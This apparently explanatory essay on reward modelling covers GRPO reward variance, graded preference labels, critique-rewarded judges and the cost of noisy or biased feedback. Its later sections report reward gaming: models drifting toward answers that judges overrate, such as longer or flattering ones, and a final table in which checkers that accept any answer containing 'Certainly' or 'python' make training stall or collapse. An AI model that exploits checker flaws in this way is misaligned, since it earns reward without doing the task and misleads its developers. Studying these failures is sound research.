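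*Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless cites the paper as having verified that lower variance slows GRPO down. The GRPO runs do show that training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most. This is partly an effect of scale, because the same change in a policy produces a larger rise when the reward model's scores for its answers are further apart.

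The number of answers per prompt also matters, and Razin and colleagues' general settings specify two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, standardising the two rewards leaves only the sign of their difference. The higher-scoring answer gets the same advantage whether it leads by 0.01 or by 1, so the policy can learn only which answer scored higher from the reward model.

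In the example, 20% of random pairs contain the best and worst answers, and 12% contain the best and middling answers. The correct rewards push towards the best answer in both kinds of pair. The swapped rewards push towards it in the first kind but away from it in the second, so their net push towards it is a quarter as large (20 − 12 = 8, compared with 20 + 12 = 32).

### Spacing still matters in larger groups

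With more than two answers, standardising the rewards removes their overall scale but keeps their relative spacing. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 still reinforce the best answer more strongly than rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, because the middle answer gets no credit.

Yang and colleagues tested whether GRPO learns faster when rewards are better spaced. For each group of eight answers, their method spreads the rewards as widely as fixed limits allow, without changing the average reward or reversing the order of any two answers. They prove that the new rewards take at most three different values, so most answers end up at the top or bottom of the scale. In experiments with two reward models and a Pythia policy, they also measured true quality with ArmoRM, and it rose faster than with ordinary GRPO.

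This gain probably came from the change in spacing between the rewards. Simply stretching the rewards could not have caused it, because GRPO would have undone the stretching. The method also gives some unequal answers the same reward, which makes the rewards less accurate by Razin and colleagues' definition, even though the model trains faster with them.

It would not always help. With limits of 0 and 1, it turns 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 into 0.014, 1 and 1. The average is still 0.507, but the best answer now ties with the middle one, and the standardised push on the best answer falls from 0.33 to 0.20.

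### Small differences and noise

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues multiplied rewards that were too close together by a large number to spread them out, but the pattern of results stayed the same. They point out that when the variance is low, a gradient estimated from a few answers may be mostly noise, and multiplying the rewards magnifies the noise as much as the signal.

Standardising has the same weakness. Suppose a reward model's scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, perhaps because of wording that has nothing to do with quality. Noise then makes up 62% of the variance for a prompt whose answers have rewards of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, but less than 0.1% for one with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change these proportions, but it gives the two prompts equal weight, whereas the noisy one would otherwise affect the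 policy about 30 times less.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a reward model supplied continuous, noisy scores, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

The problem is especially clear when engineers add a small bonus to the main reward as a hint. If every attempt fails, the main reward is the same for all of them, and the bonus may supply most of the remaining variation. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges these small differences to the usual scale. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows that making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because the division cancels its coefficient. In that paper, a bonus for correct predictions caused the training of language-model agents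 to collapse.

Leaving out the division can also keep a model from learning part of its task. *GDPO* (2026) describes training a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. The model used the right format 76% of the time with the division and never without it, although its average accuracy was almost the same (about 30% with the division and 29% without).

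*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why dividing by the standard deviation can help when rewards are pass or fail. When a prompt's rewards vary little, its gradient also changes more slowly as the parameters move. A larger step is then safe, and dividing by a small standard deviation produces one. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no clear difference at 7 billion. The theory assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't contradict the finding that the division is harmful when scores are noisy.

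Another option is to drop prompts with low reward variance. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured how much of each update came from the rewards and how much from penalties and other general terms. The contribution from the rewards grew steadily with the variance, while the contribution from the general terms stayed the same. On low-variance prompts, the general terms dominated and pushed the model towards reasoning that hardly depended on the prompt. Training only on the prompts with the most variance improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and programming.

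Filtering out prompts with low reward variance extends the practice of discarding groups whose answers all get the same reward. But a reward model that scored answers at random could have high variance on every prompt, and the filter would then keep them all.

### How well ranking accuracy predicts training results

If spacing, noise and the policy all matter, a benchmark that tests only ranking should be a poor guide to how well a reward model trains other models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the Pythia experiment, tested this on a larger scale in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again using ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. The correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Results with GRPO were similar, so standardising the rewards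 did not make accuracy a good predictor.

They also tried a more lenient measure of accuracy, which ignores a ranking error if both answers score below the policy's average, because training will push the policy away from the worse answer anyway. This measure usually predicted improvement better, but the correlations were still below 0.4. Accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement much better than accuracy on a general benchmark, which fits the idea that a reward model needs to distinguish between the answers the policy currently gives.

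Sometimes a reward model that scores well on benchmarks makes the trained model worse, rather than just teaching it slowly. *R-Align* (2026) compares two AI judges that did about equally well on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same eight-billion-parameter model, and rewards rose steadily both times. The model kept improving on separate tests with one judge, but its performance collapsed with the other. Low variance can't explain the collapse, because the model was learning to earn more reward. The second judge was rewarding the wrong things, and the benchmarks hadn't revealed this.

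Ranking accuracy is still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that benchmark scores are a good guide to how well a reward model works in best-of-N sampling. It describes a good score as necessary but not sufficient for training a policy.

### Getting stuck on a mediocre answer

Training can be slow even when the rewards are true and have high variance. Shang and colleagues give an example in which the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and the rest earn −1. At first, the rewards clearly separate the mediocre answer from the bad ones. If the policy gives the mediocre answer much more often than the best one, training makes the mediocre answer dominant before the best answer can catch up.

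Suppose the policy now gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time, the best one 0.1% of the time and bad ones otherwise. The average reward is 0.784, and the push on the best answer is only 0.001 × (1 − 0.784), or about 0.0002, so the policy can stay in this state for a very long time. Shang and colleagues prove that falsely giving the mediocre answer the lowest reward can speed up training by an arbitrarily large amount, because the policy then moves directly towards the best answer. The proof assumes that training on one answer has no direct effect on similar ones. Without that assumption, learning a mediocre answer that resembles the best one may help the policy learn the best one.

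The same thing can happen when engineers give partial credit. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting its response with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model could end up learning only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the pass-or-fail reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked well.

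In some cases, however, the model learned both instructions quickly with partial credit but did not learn with pass-or-fail scoring. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which a model that almost never succeeded did better when training started with partial credit and later switched to pass-or-fail scoring.

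## Do graded ratings and written critiques train better models than simple choices?

Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, which don't record how much better the chosen answer was. In the earlier example, five essays deserve 52, 58, 63, 70 and 81 marks. A judge who compares the first essay with the second, and then with the fifth, would choose against the first both times, even though it is 6 marks worse than the second and 29 marks worse than the fifth.

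A developer can recover some of this information from disagreements among many judges, but it may be cheaper to ask one judge how strong the preference is. A common scale has seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "about the same" to "significantly better". A rating on this scale can carry up to 2.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for a simple choice.

### Putting the strength into the loss

The Bradley-Terry loss for one comparison is −log σ(g), where g is the winner's score minus the loser's and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have adapted it to graded preferences.

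For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin m from the gap g between the two responses' scores, which makes the loss −log σ(g − m). It tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". If the reward model already scores the winner two points higher, the loss without a margin pushes the scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(2), or 0.12. With a margin of 3, the strength is 1 − σ(−1), or 0.73, about six times as much.

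Another method multiplies the whole loss by 3, 2 or 1, with larger multipliers for stronger preferences. Neither method limits the gap between the two scores, so even a "slightly better" label keeps pushing them apart, though more weakly as the gap grows.

Soft labels do set a target for the gap. They treat "significantly better" as, say, a 95% chance that the winner is better, and "negligibly better" as a 65% chance. The loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.9 points for the first and 0.6 for the second. But someone has to choose the percentages, as with the margins, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that these methods don't describe how people decide which label to use.

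### Learning where one label ends and the next begins

Their own method borrows ordinal regression, a standard statistical tool for ordered categories. It places thresholds along the scale of score gaps and learns their positions from the data, together with the scores. If s is answer A's score minus answer B's, and a label covers the gaps between a lower threshold a and an upper threshold b, then

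P(label) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

Training minimises −log P for the labels people gave. The curve is the same as in item response theory, except that thresholds replace question difficulties.

Suppose the thresholds for A being better are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative ones for B. If A leads by two points, the model assigns a 35% probability to "better", 27% to "significantly better" and 20% to "slightly better". If the judge then picks "slightly better", training pulls the two scores closer together, because the gap that best fits that label is 1, halfway between 0.5 and 1.5. A plain choice of A would push them further apart. With graded labels, only the top and bottom ones push the scores apart without limit.

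Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on the squares of the thresholds, because training could otherwise increase the scores and thresholds without limit. Once the reward model puts every score gap between the right thresholds, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss without changing any predictions.

Three language models with seven or eight billion parameters were trained as reward models on two public datasets with seven-level labels. The table averages the six results for each method on two tests of ranking accuracy.

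| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Learned thresholds (symmetric) | 78.5% | 63.8% |

Learned thresholds did best on average, but they beat all three older methods in only seven of the twelve comparisons. Every method in the table uses graded labels, so the table can't show whether grades are better than choices.

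In a further comparison, the reward model with learned thresholds made 282 ranking errors on RewardBench, while one trained on plain choices made 433. That is a large difference, but it comes from only one model and one dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues put more weight on the size of the errors, which fell by 87%, from an average of 3.8 points to 0.5. That drop means less than it seems to, because a reward model's scores have no fixed unit. Training on plain choices pushes scores apart without limit, while the penalty on thresholds keeps them closer together. Dividing all of the plain-choice model's scores by eight would shrink its errors by about as much without correcting any of them.

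The reward model also learned something about the strength of preferences, though less than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction gives a figure of about 85% for predictions within one level of the human label on held-out data, but on the 448 test examples the figure is 72.5%, with 29.7% exactly right. Reward models trained by the older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, did much worse, with at most 48.7% of predictions within one level.

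Shifting the training labels by one level hardly changed ranking accuracy, even when the researchers shifted every label. They explain that the thresholds move to compensate, much as an exam board can correct for a severe examiner. But the result also suggests that a reward model can rank answers well without precise labels. All of these tests measure ranking accuracy, which is a rather poor predictor of how well a reward model trains a policy.

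### Five points, three points or two

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained language models on coarser and finer ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Among other things, people rated whether each answer was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful, threatening or an attack on a group, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

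The researchers merged grades to make a three-point version of the toxicity ratings, and dropped the neutral ratings to make a binary version. They used direct preference optimisation to train seven models, with one to fourteen billion parameters, on each version. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Average toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point ratings, 0.225 with the three-point ratings and 0.198 with the binary ratings.

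The order is as expected, but the significance tests are odd. The paper reports that five-point ratings beat two-point ratings with p = 0.0141, and "marginally" beat three-point ratings with p = 0.0140. These p-values are nearly identical and well below the usual limit of 0.05, so there is no reason to call only one result marginal. The gaps, however, are 0.044 and 0.017. For both p-values to be right, the standard errors of the gaps must be 0.018 and 0.007. By the formula in the paper's supplement, this is possible only if the two-point result is more than twice as uncertain as either of the others. If all three results are equally uncertain and the first p-value is right, the second should be about 0.34.

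One of the figures may be a misprint. The advantage of five points over two is the more reliable finding, and the advantage over three is doubtful. The formula also treats the sets of results as independent, although the same seven models appear in each. Comparing each model with itself across the sets would probably have been a more sensitive test.

The models trained on binary ratings may have done worse mainly because they had fewer pairs to learn from. Direct preference optimisation, as Ali and colleagues used it, considers only which of two answers got the higher rating, not the size of the difference, so a finer scale can help only by breaking ties. Suppose five answers to a prompt receive the five different grades. The five-point scale puts all ten pairs in order, the three-point scale puts eight in order, and the binary scale, which leaves out the neutral answer, puts only four in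 order.

Ali and colleagues produced the two-point and three-point ratings by merging options after people had rated on a five-point scale. They acknowledge that people given only two options may choose differently. They also cite a 2018 study by Kreutzer and others, in which reward models learned more easily from five-point ratings than from choices between pairs, while raters agreed with one another about equally well on both.

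### What to do when raters disagree

The same paper compares ways of combining several people's ratings of one answer. On average, about three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a grade | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

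Majority voting did hardly better than picking a rater at random. With three people and five grades there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random, so majority voting must often have amounted to picking one rater's grade at random. Averaging also produces one label per answer, but each person's grade shifts it a little. Requiring full agreement discarded most of the data, which removed most of the benefit.

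Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found that the rating scale affects whether developers can do better than averaging. They had 39 people in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives, on an 11-point scale. They used the answers of up to 20 people to predict how the answers of the other 19 were spread. One method nudged the average distribution towards a typical one. The other was a small neural network that also took account of who gave which answer.

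With five-point answers, the network needed about ten people to match what averaging achieved with eighteen, or 44% fewer. With 11-point answers, it needed 54% fewer. With binary answers, it needed about seventeen instead of eighteen.

This is because averaging treats every answer as binary. It estimates how many people would give a score of 2 or less by counting how many in the sample did, regardless of whether the others gave a 3 or a 5. The network, by contrast, can learn that one person is usually harsh, so a 3 from them predicts high scores from everyone else. Similarly, an exam board's correction for harsh examiners would work much less well if examiners could only give a pass or a fail.

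Kagrecha and colleagues argue that this matters for language models because many developers collect graded comparisons and then reduce them to two or three values before training. When they scored the predictions with losses like those used for reward models, the network still needed 29% fewer people on the five-point scale. Training the network takes extra ratings, which offset part of the saving. In their worked example, 10,000 items would take 160,000 ratings instead of 200,000.

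The study did not train a language model, and its survey suited the method because the same people answered every question. The method would help less where each comparison has only one rater, or where the raters change over time. The binary version also randomly assigned neutral answers to one side or the other, which added noise that a real two-point question might not have.

### How much is half an answer worth?

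Using ratings directly as rewards requires turning grades into numbers. Ali and colleagues also tried GRPO, converting the five grades into rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Other numbers in the same order would train the model differently.

Suppose two people mark a model's answers to a problem with two parts. Both give 0 when neither part is right and 1 when both are. When only one part is right, the strict marker gives 0.2 and the lenient marker 0.8. The table shows the resulting advantages for two groups of eight answers.

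| Answers in the group | Credit for half right | Advantage of a half-right answer | Advantage of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 wrong, 2 half right, 1 right | 0.2 | +0.025 | +0.825 |
| 5 wrong, 2 half right, 1 right | 0.8 | +0.475 | +0.675 |
| 1 wrong, 5 half right, 2 right | 0.2 | −0.175 | +0.625 |
| 1 wrong, 5 half right, 2 right | 0.8 | +0.05 | +0.25 |

Early in training, the lenient marker strongly encourages half-right answers, which is useful if fully right answers are still rare. The strict marker barely encourages them at this stage. Later, the strict marker discourages half-right answers, while the lenient one still rewards them slightly. A model trained with the lenient marker is therefore more likely to keep giving half-right answers, as in the trap that Shang and colleagues described.

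The markers rank the answers identically, so a test of ranking accuracy could not distinguish between them. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, but this would not remove the difference between the markers because it keeps the relative spacing of their grades. A team that wants consistent training has to agree in advance what partial credit is for, and may want to give less partial credit as the model improves.

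### A reward for nearly convincing the listener

A program can sometimes assign partial credit without a rater. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026) trained AI models to describe a scene to one another. Several copies of one model act as speakers. Each sees a different picture of the scene and writes a message of about 60 words. A listener that sees no pictures reads the messages and answers a multiple-choice question.

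Chaudhuri and Ghosh reward speakers with the probability that the listener gives to the right option, instead of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose that in four attempts this probability is 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the listener prefers another option each time. The right-or-wrong reward would be zero for all four, so the speakers would learn nothing. With the graded reward, subtracting the average of 0.25 gives advantages of −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The graded reward also distinguishes between successful attempts if some leave the listener surer than others.

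On questions that the model could not answer without the pictures, training raised accuracy from 28.7% to as much as 35.2%. A single model that saw every picture scored 38.7%. All eight training variants used the graded reward and differed mainly in how they divided credit among the speakers. Among these variants, more specific feedback did not always lead to better learning.

Giving every speaker the same reward resulted in 34.7% accuracy. Adjusting each speaker's reward by how much worse the listener did without that speaker's message resulted in 35.2%, but the messages averaged 108 words. A third scheme also gave each speaker an individual reward, by comparing each message with others that the same speaker might have sent, but accuracy fell to 21.9%, well below where it had started.

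### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before naming the better one. Developers usually train these models with a verifiable reward of 1 if the choice matches the human label and 0 if it does not. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so one that understands half of all pairs and guesses on the rest would choose correctly 75% of the time. A third of those correct choices would be luck, but the reward would reinforce the reasoning behind them as strongly as the reasoning behind the others.

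Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a judge picks the right answer for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right one for its better structure and says both are factually correct, but the human reviewer had preferred that answer because the other contained historical errors.

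Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques for 26% of its correct choices, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a specialised judge with seven billion parameters for 44%. In mathematics, right answers with wrong reasoning were very rare, because few people or models reach the right number by chance.

The researchers counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match those of a human critique of the same pair. A judge that raised a different but valid point would fail this test, so the true shares of flawed critiques may be lower. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, the test gave the right verdict 45 times when Gemini compared the critiques and 42 times with GPT-5 mini, the cheaper model they used for training. When GPT-5 mini was asked whether a critique was sound without a human critique to compare it with, it was right only 24 times.

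Their remedy is a reward with an extra step:

- 0 if the judge chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer with a critique that doesn't match the human one
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and the critique matches, where λ is at most 1

A badly formatted reply gets a reward of −1. Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at one pair and always chooses correctly, but only three of its critiques match. The usual reward is the same for all eight attempts, so the judge learns nothing from them. With λ = 1, the three attempts with matching critiques have an advantage of +0.625, and the other five have −0.375.

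Most datasets have no human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the critique reward for data without them. They had to keep updating this model because its accuracy fell as the judge's style of critique changed. Using the critique reward for data with human critiques and the plain reward for the rest gave worse results than using the plain reward throughout.

The seven-billion-parameter judge trained with the critique reward scored higher on all seven benchmarks than one trained the same way without it. The paper reports averages of 0.6481 and 0.6158, a gain of 3.2 percentage points. However, the seven scores it lists for the better judge average only 0.634, which makes the gain about 1.9 points.

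The effect on a model trained with these judges was larger. Wang and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of the same small language model for 100 steps, then had four other AI models compare the results. The model trained by the critique-rewarded judge won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter, so extra length doesn't explain its wins. The paper reports only one trained model per judge, so some of the difference could be luck. But it is quite possible for a small gain in ranking accuracy to accompany a clear gain in the trained model, because the two are only loosely related.

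### Feedback that a model reads

Wang and colleagues' method starts from human-written critiques, but it trains the judge with a numerical reward and never shows it the critiques. A critique affects only whether that reward is 1 or 1 + λ. The language model that the judge then trains also receives only scores. The details in a critique, such as which historical claim was wrong, can therefore affect training only through a reward with a few possible values.

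A model can also use a critique to revise its answer, with no change to its weights. The same paper tests this by giving critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro and telling it to rewrite answers only as the critiques required. With the better judge's critiques, 87% of the rewritten programs passed a coding test, compared with 82% with the other judge's critiques and 77% for the original answers. Gemini is much stronger than the model that wrote those answers, and may have fixed some mistakes that no critique mentioned. The gap between the two judges is therefore better evidence of the critiques' effect than the gain over the original answers, because Gemini rewrote the answers for both judges.

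Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, tested how much a model gains from reading detailed feedback instead of only the result. An AI agent writes a program that plays a competitive game, tests it against programs written by human contestants, and revises it. The agent's weights stay fixed, so whatever it learns goes into the program and its notes. It can play up to 128 test matches against opponents it chooses and have the program rated against the whole field up to 16 times.

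In one comparison, an agent based on the model GLM-5.3 either got full replays of its test matches or learned only whether it had won. The table gives the Elo rating and rank of the agent's best program. A program rated 100 Elo points above its opponent has an expected score of 64% against it.

| Game | With replays | Win or not | Expected score of the first against the second |
|---|---|---|---|
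| Pacman | 2,236 (1st) | 1,710 (11th) | 95% |
| AntWar | 1,119 (9th) | 881 (22nd) | 80% |
| Miracle | 1,528 (15th) | 1,461 (23rd) | 60% |

Results vary a great deal from run to run. In Pacman, GLM-5.3 scored 2,097 in one part of the paper and 2,704 in another, apparently with the same settings. The benefit still looks real in Pacman and AntWar, where every score the paper gives for GLM-5.3 with replays and opponents of its own choice is above the win-or-not score. It does not look real in Miracle, where the agent's main score with replays was 1,437, slightly below its score without them. The win-or-not agent also got its rating and rank from the full evaluations, so its feedback was less detailed but still more than a single bit.

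The agent's work on Dorado, a game about mining gold and recruiting heroes, shows how detailed feedback helps. A loss alone doesn't show which of hundreds of lines of code was at fault. During a run with replays, the agent stopped counting dead miners as working, stopped sending several miners to one mine, where the extra miners add nothing, and began to track when each mine was open. Its program rose from 41st place to 14th, then to 3rd after it concentrated upgrades on two heroes, and eventually to 2nd. Policy gradient would have had to find such changes by trying many variations and seeing which won more often.

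Some of the benefit may not come from feedback. In another test, the agent saw only replays of matches between other players' programs, along with its own full ratings. It still reached first place in Pacman. Compared with the main run, where it studied its own matches, it did better in Miracle (15th instead of 26th) but worse in AntWar (19th instead of 5th). The replays contain no judgement of the agent's own play, so they work more like lessons, as explanations for students partly do.

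Learning by reading also has limits. The agent keeps only what it writes down, so a new agent without those notes would have to start over. Yang and colleagues tripled the number of matches and evaluations for four games in which GLM-5.3 had done poorly. The model's best program improved in two games and stayed the same in the other two.

### When every correct answer earns the same

Training a model on a reward can also affect how varied its answers are. If two different answers to a problem are both correct, a right-or-wrong reward gives each a 1, so a policy that always gives the first answer scores the same as one that gives each answer half the time. Which policy the model learns depends on how it is trained.

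Suppose a policy gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer otherwise. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.5. The push from policy gradient is then 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 for A and 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 for B. A gets four times the push only because the policy already gives it four times as often. The update makes A even more common relative to B, so at the next step A gets more than four times B's push.

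| Chance of a correct answer | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 40% | 10% |
| 87% | 78% | 9% |
| 96% | 91% | 6% |
| 99% | 96% | 3% |

These figures come from following the exact gradient in very small steps. Answer B is always correct and its logit never falls, but its probability keeps falling because A's logit rises faster. If the two answers had started equally likely, the exact gradient would have kept them equal. But real training uses a few sampled answers at a time, so one answer would soon become more likely by chance, and the same process would widen the gap. Once every sampled answer is correct, all the advantages are zero, so the reward does nothing to make B more likely again.

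The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model counteracts this. The policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the starting probability of every correct answer by the same factor. At 99% correct, it would give A 79% of the time and B 20%, which keeps the original ratio of four to one. How close a real model gets to that ratio depends on the strength of the penalty and the length of training. The example also leaves out that, in a real model, raising the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of similar ones.

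Losing B doesn't matter to someone who wants one correct answer to this problem. It may matter if B's method also works on harder problems where A's method fails, because the model will seldom try that method. A graded reward would not necessarily help. It could favour the clearer of two correct answers, which a right-or-wrong reward can't do, but the policy would then move towards that answer by design. To keep both answers, developers need to reward variety or hold the policy closer to the model it started from.

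## What does wrong feedback cost, compared with coarse feedback?

The right-or-wrong reward in that example never made a mistake, but real checkers do. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards and their errors. In one study, researchers rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms, such as 0.5 for 1/2, and four set-ups of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the rewritten answers. In another, AI judges approved a response that contained only a colon.

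A pass mark that everyone clears doesn't distinguish good answers from bad ones. A wrong verdict can rate a bad answer above a good one, but how much harm this does depends mainly on whether the errors are random or favour something the learner can produce.

### Random errors

Suppose a checker gives right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, but flips each verdict at random with probability e. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

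(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

If a checker gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and rejected answers 0, and it misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, right answers get 0.8 on average and wrong ones get 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.6. At an error rate of 50%, the gap is zero, and above 50%, wrong answers get more reward than right ones. If the checker accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones at different rates, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two rates.

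More attempts can make up for a smaller gap. For a learner who succeeds half the time, the verdicts vary as much as error-free ones would, but the gap they show is only 0.6 times as large. The learner needs 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many verdicts to be equally sure of it. Errors do more harm when success is rare. At a 5% success rate, the same checker correctly passes 4% of attempts and wrongly passes 19%, so the learner needs about ten times as many verdicts as it would without errors.

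Measured in bits, a checker that is wrong one time in five can be about as informative as one that is never wrong but passes nearly everything. When a learner succeeds half the time, a verdict with a 20% chance of being wrong gives 0.28 bits of information. A verdict that is always right gives 0.29 bits when the learner passes 95% of the time.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model how random errors in feedback affect GRPO. In their model, right answers eventually displace wrong ones as long as the gap is positive, and errors only slow training. Halving the gap roughly doubles the number of steps, provided each step averages over enough answers for chance variation to average out. Their formulas imply a greater slowdown late in training. With perfect verdicts, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time, so a tenfold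 reduction takes about three times as long. If the checker rejects some right answers, the share falls only in inverse proportion to the training time, and the same reduction takes ten times as long.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which leaves a gap of only 0.2. One of Alibaba's Qwen models still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 76% with correct rewards. With half the rewards reversed, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the formula does not predict. In another study, which fixed the amount of training and penalised drift from the starting model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 31 points.

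### Students who heard false verdicts

Hirst (2013), in *An Examination of the Effects of Feedback Accuracy on Academic Task Acquisition*, tested how people learn from wrong verdicts. In the first of two studies, 64 undergraduates learned made-up names for five unfamiliar shapes. A computer showed a shape with five names, and the student clicked one and saw "Correct" or "Incorrect". For three groups of 16, the computer reversed 25%, 50% or 75% of these verdicts for the first 160 to 300 trials, then reversed none. A fourth group saw only true verdicts. Students mastered the task if they gave 15 right answers in a row within 500 trials in total.

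| False verdicts | Gap (1 − 2e) | Mastered during false feedback | Mastered after correction | Average trials to mastery after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 of 16 | 10 of the other 12 | 54 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 102 |
| 75% | −0.5 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 136 |

Hirst concludes that inaccurate feedback prevented learning, but for two of the groups the feedback gave no usable evidence for the right names. When 50% of the feedback was false, "Correct" was equally likely after a right or a wrong answer. When 75% was false, "Correct" was more likely after a wrong answer, and some students learned wrong names. One student chose the same wrong name for a shape 90% of the time.

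Only the group with 25% false verdicts shows how people cope with feedback that is unreliable but still informative. Its share of right answers did not differ significantly from that of the group with true verdicts, although a test with groups of 16 could easily miss a real difference. The task was also harder than a 25% error rate suggests. Of 100 blind guesses among five names, 20 would be right, and 15 of those would earn "Correct". But 20 of the 80 wrong guesses would also earn "Correct", so more than half of a beginner's "Correct" verdicts would be false. Students who knew the names also had to keep choosing them after false "Incorrect" verdicts, because the chance of giving 15 right answers in a row without getting such a verdict is 1.3%.

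Hirst also concludes that false feedback slowed learning after the correction. But students who had learned nothing would also have needed time to learn the names, so the delay alone doesn't show a lasting effect. In the second study, which allows a fairer comparison, four preschool children each learned to identify a country, an insect, a river and a moon on printed sheets. For each child, the feedback was entirely true on one task and 25%, 50% or 75% false on the others. A right answer normally earned praise and a token.

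All four children mastered the task that had true feedback from the start, and none mastered another task before the correction. But for two of them, the false feedback lasted only about 15 trials per task, and mastery required ten right answers in a row. These two had mastered the task with true feedback in 11 and 14 trials. After the correction, they needed 10 to 34 trials to master the other tasks, with an average of 18.5. That suggests the false feedback had some after-effect, but the evidence comes from only two children.

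The children's reactions also show that people learn from what they think feedback means. One child, praised for an answer and then not praised for the same answer, asked, "Why do you keep doing that?" On the task with true feedback, the experimenter said "Nice try" after mistakes, and another child kept repeating a wrong answer. That child mastered the task only after the experimenter started saying that the answer was wrong and suggesting that the child try another.

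### Errors that follow a pattern

More feedback doesn't help if the errors all favour the same thing. Suppose one answer is worth 7 points and a longer one is worth 6, but judges tend to add 2 points for length. Each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 3. If one judge scores each answer, the longer one wins 59% of the time. If a developer averages 100 judges' scores, the longer one wins 99% of the time. Without the bias, the same averaging would cut its chance of winning from 41% to 1%.

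Training moves the model towards whatever the judges overrate, such as longer or more flattering answers. The share of false verdicts can therefore rise during training, even though the judges haven't changed.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and patterned errors by adding them to a perfect checker's verdicts. They trained two language models on long sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both models began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% when trained with true verdicts. The table gives the typical outcomes, with final scores from Gupta and Joshi's review where available.

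| Checker's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower, usually with a similar final score |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, because the model first has to drop the format |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64% right |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% right |

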